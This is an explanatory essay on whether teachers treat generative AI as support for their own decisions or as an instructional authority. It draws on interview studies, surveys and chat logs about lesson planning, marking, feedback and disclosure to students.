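# How teachers see generative AI: as an aid to their own decisions or as a source of instruction

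## The two roles AI can play in teaching

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that writes text or makes images in reply to a request in ordinary language. Teachers use it to plan lessons, write worksheets and quizzes, draft comments on students' work and, less often, mark that work. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that surveys teachers, reports that 37% of lower-secondary teachers used AI for their job in 2024.

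Teachers can use the same AI software in two roles. When it serves as decision support, it provides ideas, drafts or advice, and the teacher decides what to use. When it serves as an instructional authority, its output determines what students learn, how the lesson runs or what mark a piece of work gets, without the teacher's own judgement. The perceived role of AI is what a teacher thinks it is for. This may be either role or something in between, and it may differ from how the teacher uses AI.

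### Before, during and after a lesson

Madeline Hunter, who ran the University of California's elementary school in Los Angeles, thought of teaching as a stream of decisions. Hunter (1979) explained in *Teaching is Decision Making* that curriculum guides and textbooks may set the general goals, but the teacher must still decide each day how difficult to make the work and when the class is ready for something harder. During the lesson, the teacher watches how students cope and decides whether to explain again, set more practice, move on, or stop because the moment is wrong. Afterwards, the teacher reviews the students' work and adjusts the next lesson.

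Teachers make these decisions at very different speeds. *Classroom Decision-Making* (1991), which draws on the education researcher Philip Jackson, describes planning and grading as deliberate work, in which teachers weigh evidence and guess at the results of different choices. Once students enter the room, teachers have little time for that and do what Hunter called deciding "on your feet".

Teachers can use generative AI most easily outside lessons, when they have time to type a request, read the reply and ask again, which they can't do while teaching a full class. They therefore mostly use it before lessons, for plans and materials, and afterwards, for marking, comments and messages to parents. When AI is used during a lesson, it is often because students are using it themselves, without the teacher taking part in the exchange.

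### One fractions lesson, four ways

Teachers can take many positions between using AI as decision support and treating it as an instructional authority. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, and sorted each teacher's position on twelve tasks into four grades: no AI, ideas or checking only, a draft that the teacher edits or reviews, and substantial or near-final help. To illustrate these grades, suppose a class is learning to divide by a fraction by turning the divisor upside down and multiplying, so that 3/4 ÷ 1/2 becomes 3/4 × 2/1, or 3/2.

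A teacher planning a lesson without AI remembers that last year's class could carry out the rule for dividing fractions but didn't understand why it worked. She decides to open by asking how many half-metre pieces there are in a ribbon three-quarters of a metre long (one and a half). Then she writes eight problems, easiest first.

A teacher can use AI only as a source of ideas. For example, she might ask ChatGPT for ten ways to show what dividing by a fraction means and get a list that includes paper strips, number lines, pizza and measuring cups. Her school owns measuring cups, so she takes that idea and ignores the rest. She still chooses the lesson's goal, order and problems herself.

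A teacher asks AI for a complete fifty-minute lesson plan and edits the draft. The draft puts the rule in the first five minutes, so she moves it to the end, and she cuts two problems with mixed numbers because this class has not learned them yet. Most of the words in the plan come from the AI, but it is harder to say who made the choices she left unchanged. She kept the draft's twenty minutes of silent practice, for example, perhaps because she approved of it and perhaps because she never thought about it.

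In a bad week, the teacher types the same request, prints the near-final plan and teaches it as it stands. The class meets the rule in minute five and mixed numbers in minute thirty because the plan puts them there. The AI's output now determines the level of difficulty and when to move on, which Hunter counted among the teacher's daily decisions. Nobody set out to give the AI instructional authority, and the teacher may well still describe it as a helper.

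This scale measures how much of the work the AI produced, so it can miss whether the teacher is still making the decisions. A second teacher could check the same plan line by line against the syllabus, find nothing to change and teach it word for word, and she would still be the one deciding. One government-school teacher in the Punjab interviews got the top grade for his use of AI to draft tests, and he checked the questions against the textbook. *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that separates automation from teacher control. It distinguishes high automation with little teacher control (replacement), low automation with high control (complementarity), and high levels of both (augmentation). The fourth step of the fractions lesson therefore amounts to instructional authority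 only when the teacher has skipped judging the plan as well as writing it.

Other scales describe whole classrooms. IREX, a non-profit that works on education, distinguishes between AI as assistant, partner and lead. When AI is the lead, a platform runs instruction and assessment while teachers concentrate on mentoring and student well-being.

### Consulting AI and relying on it

*Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (Li and Su, 2026) distinguishes consulting AI from relying on it. Teachers consult AI when they request or view its output, and they begin to rely on it when that output changes an interpretation, a message or a decision. A survey would count a teacher who reads ten suggestions and uses none of them as an AI user, even though the AI changed nothing about the lesson.

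In their example, a teacher has several pieces of student writing to assess. She asks an approved tool to sort observations under the headings of a rubric (a written list of marking criteria) and draft some comments, then checks each observation against the writing and revises the comments. If she had already made up her mind about the writing and used only a sentence or two from the tool, the AI affected her comments but not her judgement. If one of its observations changed her view of a student, she is relying on the AI more heavily and needs stronger reasons to trust it.

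Reliance is also different from trust. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) treats trust as an attitude that helps predict reliance, and reliance as a behavior. For example, a teacher can have a low opinion of chatbots and still use a quiz written by one.

According to *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), researchers usually measure reliance by recording a person's decision, showing them the AI's advice, and then seeing whether the decision changes. Counting how often people agree with the AI would be misleading, because a teacher who was already going to give an essay 7 out of 10 agrees with an AI mark of 7 without relying on it.

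None of this makes reliance bad. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) treats it as appropriate when people accept sound advice and reject flawed advice. That leaves two ways to go wrong:

- **Over-reliance** is following AI output when it is wrong. Say the AI's answer key for the fractions quiz has 3/8 for 3/4 ÷ 1/2, which is the answer to a multiplication. The teacher marks from the key, and every child who wrote 3/2 loses a point.
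- **Under-reliance** is rejecting AI output when it is right. The key has 1/6 for 2/3 ÷ 4. The teacher, in a hurry, forgets to turn the 4 upside down, gets 8/3 and "corrects" the key.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Either mistake could be a one-off slip. Psychologists are more interested in steady leanings, and they have described one in each direction.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two kinds of error that result, both familiar from aviation and other monitoring jobs. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on advice that is wrong. A teacher using software to mark fractions quizzes might reread only the three papers it flagged and miss a mistake in a fourth, or leave a correct answer marked wrong because the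 software marked it that way.

The same report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. They were not teachers marking homework, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the effort finding seems likely to matter in schools, since every correction adds to the time a teacher needs to mark sixty papers.

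*Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* examines software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. It argues that a figure such as "87%" looks precise and can settle a teacher's impression of an essay before she has read it closely, even if she knows that such tools make mistakes.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice because a machine produced it. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), a review of this research, reports that people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make an error, even when it does better than humans overall. It also cites research that found the reverse, "algorithm appreciation", in other settings. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) concludes that these attitudes depend on context and that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field. This could also be true of experienced teachers.

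*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* defines aversion as discounting advice simply because it comes from an algorithm, whatever its content or usefulness. A teacher who rejects an AI's lesson plan because her class has not studied mixed numbers has a good reason, so she does not fit this definition. Li and Su cite a simulation in which educators generally preferred their own judgement and sometimes consulted an algorithm's course recommendations. These educators may have been averse to the algorithm, or they may have known something it did not. To tell which, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its stated source.

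### Why a lesson plan is harder to check than a sum

Judging whether someone over-relies or under-relies on AI requires a way to tell whether the AI was right. Anyone can check that 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 3/2 by multiplying 3/2 by 1/2 to get 3/4. There is no equivalent check for a lesson plan. Farooq and colleagues write that a plan has no "ground-truth label", the machine learning term for a known correct answer to score it against.

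Hunter gives an example of a teaching decision with "no predetermined correct answer". Johnny is just catching on to the upside-down rule for fractions when recess arrives. Research suggests that he should do two or three more problems while the idea is fresh. But his team has a baseball game, and if he thinks he will be late, he will be distracted and may come to associate fractions with feeling miserable. A lesson plan contains dozens of choices like this one. Several different plans can be good, and a plan that suits one class may fail with another.

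Teachers can compare the plan with a standard outside the AI, such as a textbook, syllabus or rubric. Farooq and colleagues borrow from the assessment researcher Sadler the idea that judging work requires understanding the standard, being able to compare the work with it, and having some way to act on the difference. One of their interviewees generated a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the prescribed textbook. The other questions may have been sound, but they were no use to students who would sit an exam on that book.

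Other standards are harder to pin down. A plan's quality depends partly on how well it fits particular students, and much of the knowledge needed to judge that is only in the teacher's head. Teachers also judge a lesson's activities by whether they serve its objectives. If one AI reply supplies both, the activities will tend to look right because they match the objectives, but the teacher still needs another way to decide whether the objectives are right for the class.

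Li and Su warn that fluent text can make people feel they have enough evidence when they do not, and that an AI's repeated agreement within one conversation is not independent confirmation. They also cite an experiment in which 269 German trainee teachers practised diagnosing students' difficulties. Compared with fixed feedback from experts, feedback that ChatGPT adapted to each trainee improved their written justifications but did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions.

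Teachers' reliance on AI lesson plans is hard to study. The method of recording a person's decision, showing them advice and checking whether they change the decision comes from tasks with checkable answers. It also needs a first decision to compare with, and teachers usually ask ChatGPT for a plan because they have not written one.

### What teachers say, what they do, and what they do when the AI is wrong

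The evidence on teachers and AI addresses three different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Surveys and interviews are the only practical way to learn what role teachers believe AI plays, but they are weaker evidence of what teachers do. Farooq and colleagues acknowledge that their grades reflect what teachers reported doing or said they would do, which nobody observed. Teachers can also hold opinions about AI that aren't based on experience. The OECD found that 57% of lower-secondary teachers think AI helps teachers draft or improve lesson plans, while 37% had used AI for their job. If both figures describe the same group of teachers, at least one in five held that view without having used AI at work.

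To find out what teachers do, researchers need records of the work itself, such as logs that keep each AI draft beside the version the teacher used. Farooq and colleagues recommend studies of this kind. But if a draft is unchanged, the logs can't show whether the teacher read it carefully and approved it or never read it.

Neither method shows what happens when the AI is wrong, because in ordinary use nobody has established which outputs were wrong. To find out, researchers have to choose a task with a known answer, plant an error in the AI's advice, and see who catches it. That is how they learned that teachers let harsh AI marks stand. Such experiments suit quizzes and marking much better than lesson planning, which was among the tasks that the teachers in Punjab were most willing to hand over.

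## How teachers describe the role of AI in their work

When researchers ask teachers what AI is for, most describe some kind of assistant. Some prefer "thought partner", "collaborator" or "starting point". In these descriptions the teacher stays in charge, which would make AI an aid to the teacher's own decisions, but it is harder to tell which decisions the teacher has kept. A few of the same teachers also recall turning to AI for things they did not know.

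### Relief and displacement

For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers from one US school district in spring 2025. The district has more than 38,000 students, who together speak over 160 languages, and about three-quarters of them qualify for free or cheaper school meals. It had adopted MagicSchool AI, a generative AI service built for teachers, and encouraged staff to try it, but had no formal policy on AI in classrooms. In hour-long video calls, the teachers described how they had come across AI, how they used it, and what opportunities and problems they saw.

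Many of the teachers wanted relief from their workload. A middle-school social studies teacher with more than ten years' experience said that teachers work about 80 hours a week, and that marking and writing lesson plans left her with less to give in the classroom. She said AI was "like having an assistant" who could do the more bureaucratic work. A high-school teacher of multilingual students valued AI as much for company as for the time it saved. She said that teachers are isolated even though they constantly work with people, and that AI gave her ideas when she was exhausted.

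Teachers in larger samples also describe relief. In a Gallup poll reported in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026), 64% of the educators who had used AI said it freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them.

Some teachers worry instead that AI will take over the thinking and the contact with students that make the job worth doing. Another high-school teacher in the district said that using AI felt "kind of like it's cheating", because people in education should be able to come up with their own ideas. "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?" she asked.

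Whether handing a task to AI counts as relief or displacement depends on whether the teacher considers the task paperwork, and teachers disagree about planning in particular. The social studies teacher did not consider lesson plans the best use of her time. EdSurge's *Teaching Tech*, which summarizes a two-year project with teachers across the United States, also lists lesson planning as an administrative task. Hunter, by contrast, saw planning as where the teacher decided how difficult to make the work. So two teachers can both call AI an assistant when they have handed over quite different parts of their jobs.

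### The limits teachers set

The teachers in the district also had rules for using AI. A middle-school science and social studies teacher said it was "not okay" to ask AI for a lesson plan and teach it without going through it. A high-school social studies teacher called AI "a starting point" for tests and feedback, and said teachers should edit what it produces and then grade the writing themselves. A literacy teacher said she fact-checks nearly everything before she posts it.

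Some of these checks would not catch a bad lesson. One middle-school teacher reviews whatever AI gives her because "you still want it to sound like you". That check makes sense for an email to parents, and a colleague of hers noticed at once when their principal started writing with AI. But a fractions plan that introduces the rule in the first five minutes could pass it after a little rewording. Privacy rules serve a different purpose. The teacher who objected to unread lesson plans sometimes pastes students' work into AI for help with grading, after removing their names. This protects the students, but it doesn't determine how much of the grading is his own judgment.

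The social studies teacher who called AI a starting point also had a plan that sounds like the opposite. They make short training videos for the district with HeyGen, software that generates an on-screen presenter, and they intended to have the avatar teach their lessons when they were absent, with the substitute pressing play. The teacher writes the scripts for the training videos. If they also wrote the scripts for the lessons, the AI would supply only a face and a voice, and the teacher would still decide the content. But a recording can't slow down when the class is lost, so either the substitute would have to make the decisions that teachers make during a lesson, or nobody would.

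These are all statements of principle, and the interviews could not show how often tired teachers broke the rule about reading the plan.

### A secretary who drafts the outline

University teachers in China describe AI in much the same way. For *Teachers’ attitudes and behavioural intentions towards AI integration in Chinese higher education*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 of them at four institutions, in subjects that included engineering, design, finance and ideological and political education. One said that AI could be "a secretary" but "cannot lead us". Another said, "I use AI; AI does not use me". An engineer said he treated AI output as "information", not "knowledge", because a professional had to check it before anyone could assume it was correct.

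In some of their examples, AI does more than a secretary would. The lecturer who insisted that AI does not use him also said he asks it to design the framework of his slides, then supplies "the flesh and blood" himself. But the framework determines the order of the material and how its parts connect, which are choices about how to teach. A lecturer who had been teaching for about two weeks said that AI played only an auxiliary role, and also that it had "completely opened up my thinking" about course design. Both statements could be true, since he may have had few settled ideas of his own for AI to assist.

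Two more experienced teachers noticed AI steering them. An associate professor with 12 years' experience enjoyed the "sparks" that AI produced while she prepared lessons, but felt she was "losing control" when its interpretations took her in directions she had not intended. A teacher of digital media art with 18 years' experience said that AI could "lead your thinking away", so he kept going back to his original request. Both could notice this because they had started with an intention, and a teacher who starts without a plan might be led just as far without noticing.

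One education researcher in the group at first found AI helpful and time-saving. After a while, it seemed to produce "the same routines again and again", and she began to depend on it less.

### The jobs teachers write for AI

Teachers who are asked to write a role for AI tend to give it more than clerical work. Kim, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Teachers to Design AI Roles for Work*, asked 15 US school teachers to plan a lesson using the psychologist Robert Gagné's nine steps of instruction. The teachers chose up to three purposes for using AI and wrote a role for AI in each. They then tried out the roles in their usual chatbot.

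The teachers wrote 44 roles for AI. About 55% were educators, such as a curriculum designer, a chemistry professor or a sixth-grade science teacher. Another 25% were professionals from outside education, such as an endangered species specialist or a historian of feudalism. In 14%, AI was a student, so that the teacher could find out how a thirteen-year-old might interpret the examples.

This is weaker evidence of deference than it looks. Teachers can open a request with "You are a chemistry professor" without believing that the software knows what a chemistry professor knows. It is a common way to steer a chatbot's vocabulary and level of detail, and the researchers had just shown the teachers how to do it. In a questionnaire beforehand, the same 15 teachers rated their trust in AI at about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

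The teachers expected different things from the AI depending on the role they gave it. When it played a student, they wanted ideas and didn't much mind whether every detail was accurate. When it played an outside professional, some wanted several options to choose from. When it played an educator, they expected classroom-ready material that followed official standards, and two wanted to do little or no editing. They also tended to give the educator roles more important tasks, most often assessing students' performance and setting out the lesson's objectives. Kim and colleagues conclude that teachers use roles to control how much authority they give the AI.

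That reading is plausible, and a teacher who wants a plan that needs no editing may still mean to check it. One of the two teachers who wanted ready-made material had a trust score of 3.33, below the middle of the scale.

### When the topic is new to the teacher

The assistant description fits least well when the teacher doesn't know the material. A high-school media teacher in Dangol and colleagues' study had more than ten years' experience, but he sometimes took on new classes and "had to learn as quick as I could". He asked ChatGPT what was new in the area and how AI could support the lesson, and the answers filled gaps in his knowledge. In China, a finance lecturer with less than six months' experience was excited that AI helped him understand his own teaching content faster. Both teachers used AI partly as a source of subject knowledge, as another teacher might use a textbook.

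Teachers can learn about a topic from AI without giving it authority over their instruction, just as they have always read up on a topic the night before and then decided what to do with it in class. But their usual safeguard, reading the output carefully, works only if they know enough to recognise a mistake. A history teacher in Kim and colleagues' study said that judging accuracy on an unfamiliar subject was "tough". A chemistry teacher with 35 years' experience worried that she had not chosen the best expert for the AI to play. Another teacher handled unfamiliar topics by asking the AI what kind of person could teach them well, so the AI both chose the expert and played the role.

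Some teachers have trusted AI more than they now think they should. A science teacher in the US district said that you can't "blindly trust" AI and that children should learn this early. She added that she was 44 and new to the technology, and hadn't known this herself but should have. In *Teaching and Learning with AI*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teachers at two private schools in Delhi. They found that the teachers were developing technical skills with AI but still had significant gaps in how critically they evaluated it, and that using AI led them to renegotiate their authority in the classroom.

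These remarks are scattered, and no researcher in these studies asked the same teachers about both a topic they knew well and one they didn't. That would be the obvious way to find out whether teachers' knowledge of a topic changes how they see AI's role.

### Sceptics and trainee teachers

Many teachers do not want AI as an assistant. Education Week (2025) surveyed 559 teachers, principals and district administrators in June and July 2025 and found that about a third expected tools like ChatGPT to have a "somewhat negative" effect on education, while another third expected a "somewhat positive" one. One respondent used AI for planning, organising ideas and "even for inspiration sometimes", but many others wrote that it was undermining students' learning. *Teachers Debate AI in Classrooms* (Solis, 2026) reports that educators remain divided over AI's role, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued,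 and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that teachers' use of it has held steady over the past year.

In the doctoral dissertation *How teachers perceive AI in their profession and classroom*, Huang (2025) sorted 34 US teachers into 10 who were generally favourable to AI, 19 neutral or ambivalent and 5 generally sceptical. One outspoken opponent accepted that AI marking could spare teachers unpaid hours and burnout, but objected that "AI doesn't know your students like you do". This teacher can often tell from a mistake in an essay what the student was trying to do, and uses that in their next conversation. On this view, teachers find out what to teach next by marking, so they lose information they need when a tool does it for them.

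Other objections have less to do with the teacher's own use of AI. A high-school English teacher in Huang's study said that AI had added to the workload, because checking whether students wrote their own essays now meant going through their documents' revision history. Another teacher was happy to use AI but feared that schools with slim budgets would enlarge classes and bring in AI programs to compensate. Teachers in those schools would then no longer choose the role of AI in their classrooms.

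Although preservice teachers grew up with the internet, *Here's What Aspiring Teachers Think of Using AI for Instruction* (Klein, 2026) reports that many of them are sceptical about the value of AI tools in their future careers. Lack of exposure does not explain this, since *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (Klein, 2026) cites a survey in which most US teacher-education programmes offered at least some instruction on AI. Some trainees oppose AI on ethical grounds, and the American Association of Colleges of Teacher Education has suggested that some of them should be able to avoid it and still qualify (Education Week, 2026).

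Trainees' opinions can also change quickly. Uwosomah and Dooly's *It Is Not the Huge Enemy* describes how the views of 46 student language teachers in the United States and Spain evolved during a ten-week joint course.

Experienced teachers can compare an AI draft with last year's plan, but trainees who use AI have less to compare it with. NEA's *Are Aspiring Educators All In on AI—or Not?* (2026), an article from the largest US teachers' union, quotes Ethan Rapp, who is training in Pennsylvania to teach history and made his first ever lesson plan with AI's help. He still noticed that some of the homeschooling resources AI gave him were irrelevant and some were "entirely made up".

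### How far to believe these accounts

The interview studies are small, and none of them drew teachers at random.

| Study | Who took part | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Dangol and colleagues | 22 teachers in one US district | Email from the district's director of educational technology; $75 gift card |
| Xiong and colleagues | 14 university teachers in China | Professional and institutional contacts |
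| Kim and colleagues | 15 US school teachers | University mailing lists and referrals; only people who had used a chatbot; $50 |
| Huang | 34 teachers and 17 administrators in the US | Partly through personal recommendations |

One study recruited teachers through an email from the director of educational technology, which will mostly attract people interested in educational technology. Of the 17 teachers in that study who reported how often they used AI, 12 used it at least a few times a week. Recruitment can also skew a sample the other way. EdSurge (2025) worked with Rethinking Schools, a publisher focused on social justice, on an earlier project with 17 teachers that set out to ask critical questions about AI in schools.

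Teachers also have good reasons to describe AI as an aid to their own decisions. Students in the US district had told one teacher "You're cheating" when they saw ChatGPT on his screen. Another teacher expected some parents to be very upset if they found out. The social studies teacher who liked having an assistant said that colleagues assume AI users are "using no thought". A teacher who doesn't always read the AI-generated plan is therefore unlikely to admit this to a researcher.

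Official guidance also describes AI as an assistant. Huang notes that by mid-2025 at least 26 US states and territories had guidance or policies on AI in schools, which generally present it as an enhancement to teachers, not a replacement. Alabama's guidelines require teachers to verify what AI produces. One teacher Huang interviewed got the idea from a visiting PhD student, who told the class to think of AI as a research assistant. The teacher said this had made AI easier to use. When teachers call AI an assistant, they may be describing how they work, or the label may be what made them comfortable working that way.

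Teachers' answers also depend on the questions they are asked. Huang asked the outspoken opponent whether AI marking might "violate your autonomy" and replace the teacher's own decision-making, which is hard to answer with an unqualified no. Dangol and colleagues asked about both opportunities and challenges, so it is unsurprising that teachers described both relief and displacement. But these questions were more open than Huang's, and the teachers supplied the details themselves.

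Accounts of teachers' views also depend on how researchers interpret their remarks. Huang had two AI models label the interview transcripts separately and a third compare their labels, and then made the final decision. One teacher complained that students were using AI to avoid learning the fundamentals. One model labeled this mainly as a worry about students' learning, and the other as a statement of the teacher's philosophy. Huang preferred the second label, which also fit the dissertation's argument that professional identity drives teachers' attitudes to AI.

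The most believable remarks are probably those that reflect poorly on the speaker, such as the science teacher's admission that she had not known to doubt AI, or the Chinese professor's feeling of losing control. Only a few remarks are like this, and most of the others show what teachers think the role of AI ought to be.

How teachers talk about AI doesn't always match how often they say they use it. One teacher described AI as an assistant for an 80-hour week but reported using it once a month. A science teacher in the same district, who thought they might be the most vocal opponent of AI in their school, reported using it once a week.

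## Which parts of the work teachers hand over

Teachers who call AI an assistant may hand over different parts of their jobs to it. To find out which parts, researchers have to ask about each task separately, or look at what teachers typed into the AI and what they did with the reply.

Farooq and colleagues interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab between March and October 2026 about twelve separate tasks. Six taught in government schools, five in private schools, one in a school run by a non-profit and one in a vocational institute. Their classes had from about six to 70 students. For each task, the interviewers asked whether the teacher would use AI, what form the help would take, how much checking the result would need and whom a mistake would affect. The table shows the teachers' grades for six of the tasks. It combines the two highest of the four grades, which are for accepting an AI draft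 and for near-final help.

| Task | No AI | Ideas or checking only | AI draft or near-final help | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Writing quizzes and tests | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Marking quizzes | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Feedback on students' work | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Learning objectives | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Encouraging and supporting students | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Nine teachers accepted AI drafts of the lesson plan, but none accepted an AI draft of its learning objectives, the statements of what students should know or be able to do by the end of the lesson. Eight either kept AI away from the objectives or let it only format them, check the wording or suggest ideas, and the ninth teacher's position was unclear. The teacher in the non-profit school said AI could propose activities and draft their order, while she decided what the pupils should learn and how the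 lesson would run.

In the fractions lesson, a teacher would decide that students should be able to explain why turning the divisor upside down works. The AI could then supply the ribbon example, the practice problems and their order. She would still make the main decision, though she may also accept the AI's choices about difficulty and pace by using its draft.

### Something to check the work against

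Farooq and colleagues call this pattern "standard-anchored delegation". Their explanation is that a teacher is answerable for whatever reaches the class, so she must check any work she hands over. To check it, she needs a standard outside the AI that defines a correct result. She must be able to state that standard and have the knowledge and time to compare the AI's output with it. She hands over the work that meets these conditions and keeps the rest. This would explain why teachers kept the objectives, which they use to judge the rest of the lesson.

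The teacher whose twelve-question paper mostly strayed from the textbook kept using AI to write tests. He taught computer science in a government school, and he said that cross-checking against the textbook turned AI from a risk into an asset. A college vice-principal banned teachers from using ChatGPT after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the prescribed textbook. The teachers kept using it informally, and the administrators kept using it for their own work.

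Teachers can also give the AI the marking standard in advance. A computer science teacher in a private school accepted AI marking for multiple-choice questions, but for other work only if the request included the full rubric. The teacher held to this even when short of time, asking "what's the point of using it?" if the AI could not do the job properly.

A teacher who doesn't understand a topic needs more than access to the textbook. A science teacher with 17 years' experience had to teach an unfamiliar topic for the IGCSE, an international exam for secondary students, and failed twice with AI support. The lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. The teacher now reads the textbook first and uses AI once the topic makes sense. This is one person's account, but it fits what other teachers said about unfamiliar topics.

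Time also matters. A mathematics teacher with classes of 50 to 70 said that polio campaigns, elections and exam invigilation had caused a month of missed lessons. The teacher predicted that colleagues returning to such a backlog would not "even consider whether the effect is negative or positive". Farooq and colleagues' explanation implies that teachers without time to check would hand over less work, but this teacher expected them to hand it over anyway and skip the checking.

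The explanation is less convincing for encouragement. Teachers judge it by what they know about a particular student, and hardly any of that is written down. A biology teacher had AI analyse his students' marks question by question, but he would not let a forecast based on marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital. Two teachers did accept help with encouragement. One wrote out the personal circumstances the message should reflect before accepting the AI's wording, and the other weighed the AI's suggestions against the student's situation.

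Farooq and colleagues take these two cases as support for their claim that teachers delegate only where a standard exists, because the two teachers turned private knowledge into a standard they could use. But if private knowledge counts as a standard once a teacher has applied it, nearly any delegated task will turn out to have had one, which makes the claim hard to test. The other eleven teachers may simply have believed that care should come from a person. Farooq and colleagues accept that this explanation fits those teachers better, since the teachers ruled AI out without considering whether they could describe the student to it.

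### Marking that students expect the teacher to do

Three government-school teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes, although a quiz with an answer key should be one of the easiest things to hand over, because anyone with the key can check the marking. One was the computer science teacher who used AI to write his question papers but marked the answers himself.

These teachers were thinking about how their students would see them. The mathematics teacher with very large classes, who presumably had the most time to save, expected students to see AI-assisted checking as a shortcut. A social studies teacher included quiz checking among the tasks that still needed the teacher's own effort. A fourth teacher, who allowed AI only a checking role, thought students would conclude that a teacher who admitted using it did not work hard.

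Four of the five private-school teachers accepted at least an AI draft for marking, compared with one of the six government-school teachers. Students' expectations might differ between the two kinds of school, but so do many other things. Some of the private schools provided planning software and training, and one gave a monthly award to a teacher for using AI in lesson plans. The government-school teachers mostly learned about AI on their own or from colleagues. Eleven teachers are too few to separate these influences.

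The refusals show that teachers do not always hand over a task just because they can check the AI's work. An answer key lets a teacher check the AI's grade, but marking also shows students that someone has looked at what they wrote.

### Telling students about it

Farooq and colleagues also used two invented cases to ask whether teachers should tell students about AI. In one, a teacher uses AI to draft personal feedback on a weak essay and edits it before sharing it. In the other, a teacher uses AI to help mark a short quiz and checks the result.

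The teachers disagreed about whether to tell students they used AI, mostly because they expected different reactions. The science teacher who had struggled with the IGCSE topic said, "I would always tell my students that I used AI", since they recognised its writing anyway. The private-school teacher who insisted on rubrics thought students would assume that AI had written everything and that the feedback would not help them, but was willing to disclose rubric-based marking because the method was easy to explain. The biology teacher was comfortable telling students about AI in assessment, but not in welcome notes or personal remarks meant to show he cared. The non-profit teacher would tell older students but not younger ones, and she expected parents who discovered AI-written messages to conclude that the school didn't care about their child.

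The one student interviewed accepted AI wording if it expressed the teacher's own judgment of the work, but did not accept feedback that the teacher had pasted in without reading it. If the student found out that a teacher had hidden their use of AI, that would be a reason to go to someone else for help.

If other students think the same way, "I used AI for this" tells them very little, because a teacher who rewrote half the comments and one who never opened the essay could both truthfully say it. Farooq and colleagues suggest that teachers instead describe their review, such as which rubric they marked against and which comments they rewrote. They propose that the software draft this statement from a log of the teacher's edits and that the teacher confirm it. That would make the statement harder to fake, although a teacher who read every comment carefully and agreed with all of them would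 have no edits to show. Nobody has tried this on students yet, and the evidence for it comes from one student and teachers' guesses about the others.

### How far the Punjab findings travel

The counts in the table are less certain than they look. One researcher graded all the interviews, and the team did not measure whether a second person would have given the same grades, because their method treats the analyst's interpretation as part of the analysis. Some grades are based on what teachers said they would do in an imagined situation. For some tasks, the interviews didn't establish a teacher's position, most often among the government-school teachers.

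The finding about learning objectives also depends on a leading question. The interviewers asked about using AI to format objectives, and ten teachers said they would use it for formatting, ideas or checking the wording. Some of them might have said yes if they had been asked about using it to write the objectives.

Punjab's schools also suit the theory unusually well. Students there sit exams on a prescribed textbook, so a teacher can check that one book to see whether a question belongs in the test. Farooq and colleagues expect a different pattern where teachers have more freedom over the curriculum.

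A survey from Kansas suggests that teachers differ at least on whether to hand over learning objectives. Andersen and Yang (2025), in *A Survey of K-12 Teachers' Perspectives on Teaching with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 73 schoolteachers, of whom 47 used generative AI for teaching. Among those 47, 35 used it to generate lesson plans and 27 to generate assessments such as rubrics and quizzes. Nearly half (23) used it to generate learning objectives, a use that no teacher in the Punjab study accepted.

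The difference between the two results is smaller than 23 versus none, because the survey offered a box to tick. A teacher who asks AI for ten possible objectives and then writes her own would probably tick it, whereas Farooq and colleagues would have put her under "ideas". American teachers can also check an objective against official standards, which list what students should learn in each grade. One teacher in the survey had put the standards into AI and built courses from them, with a pacing guide, unit plans, lesson plans and texts. By Farooq and colleagues' reasoning, teachers can hand over objectives that they can check. The Kansas answers therefore fit their explanation, but they count against the idea that teachers in general keep the objectives for themselves.

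Marking looks more similar in the two places. Only 5 of the 47 automated the grading of essays and other written answers with AI, and 8 did so for questions with fixed answers. Many more used AI to write tests than to mark them.

Andersen and Yang recruited 73 teachers through their own university's online programme. Of these, 52 were teaching while still working towards a licence, so the group may hand over more of their planning than experienced teachers do. Some of the teachers who did not use AI thought they were better at the job than it was, and one wrote, "I can do a better job in a shorter amount of time".

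### Who brings up the standards

Logs of what teachers typed show that they steer AI a lot while planning a lesson but send most AI-written comments to students without changing a word.

The largest set of logs of teachers planning with AI comes from Colleague AI, a chat service for schoolteachers. *Decoding Instructional Dialogue* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13,071 of its conversations from May 2025, which contained about 104,000 messages. Two of the seven researchers worked for the company behind the service. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each message by the kind of work it involved, such as planning, assessment or help for students learning English. Teachers asked for help with planning in 63.8% of conversations. They asked for a plan of an entire lesson in 13.5%, and more often made smaller requests, such as for help designing or adjusting a classroom activity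 (44.7%).

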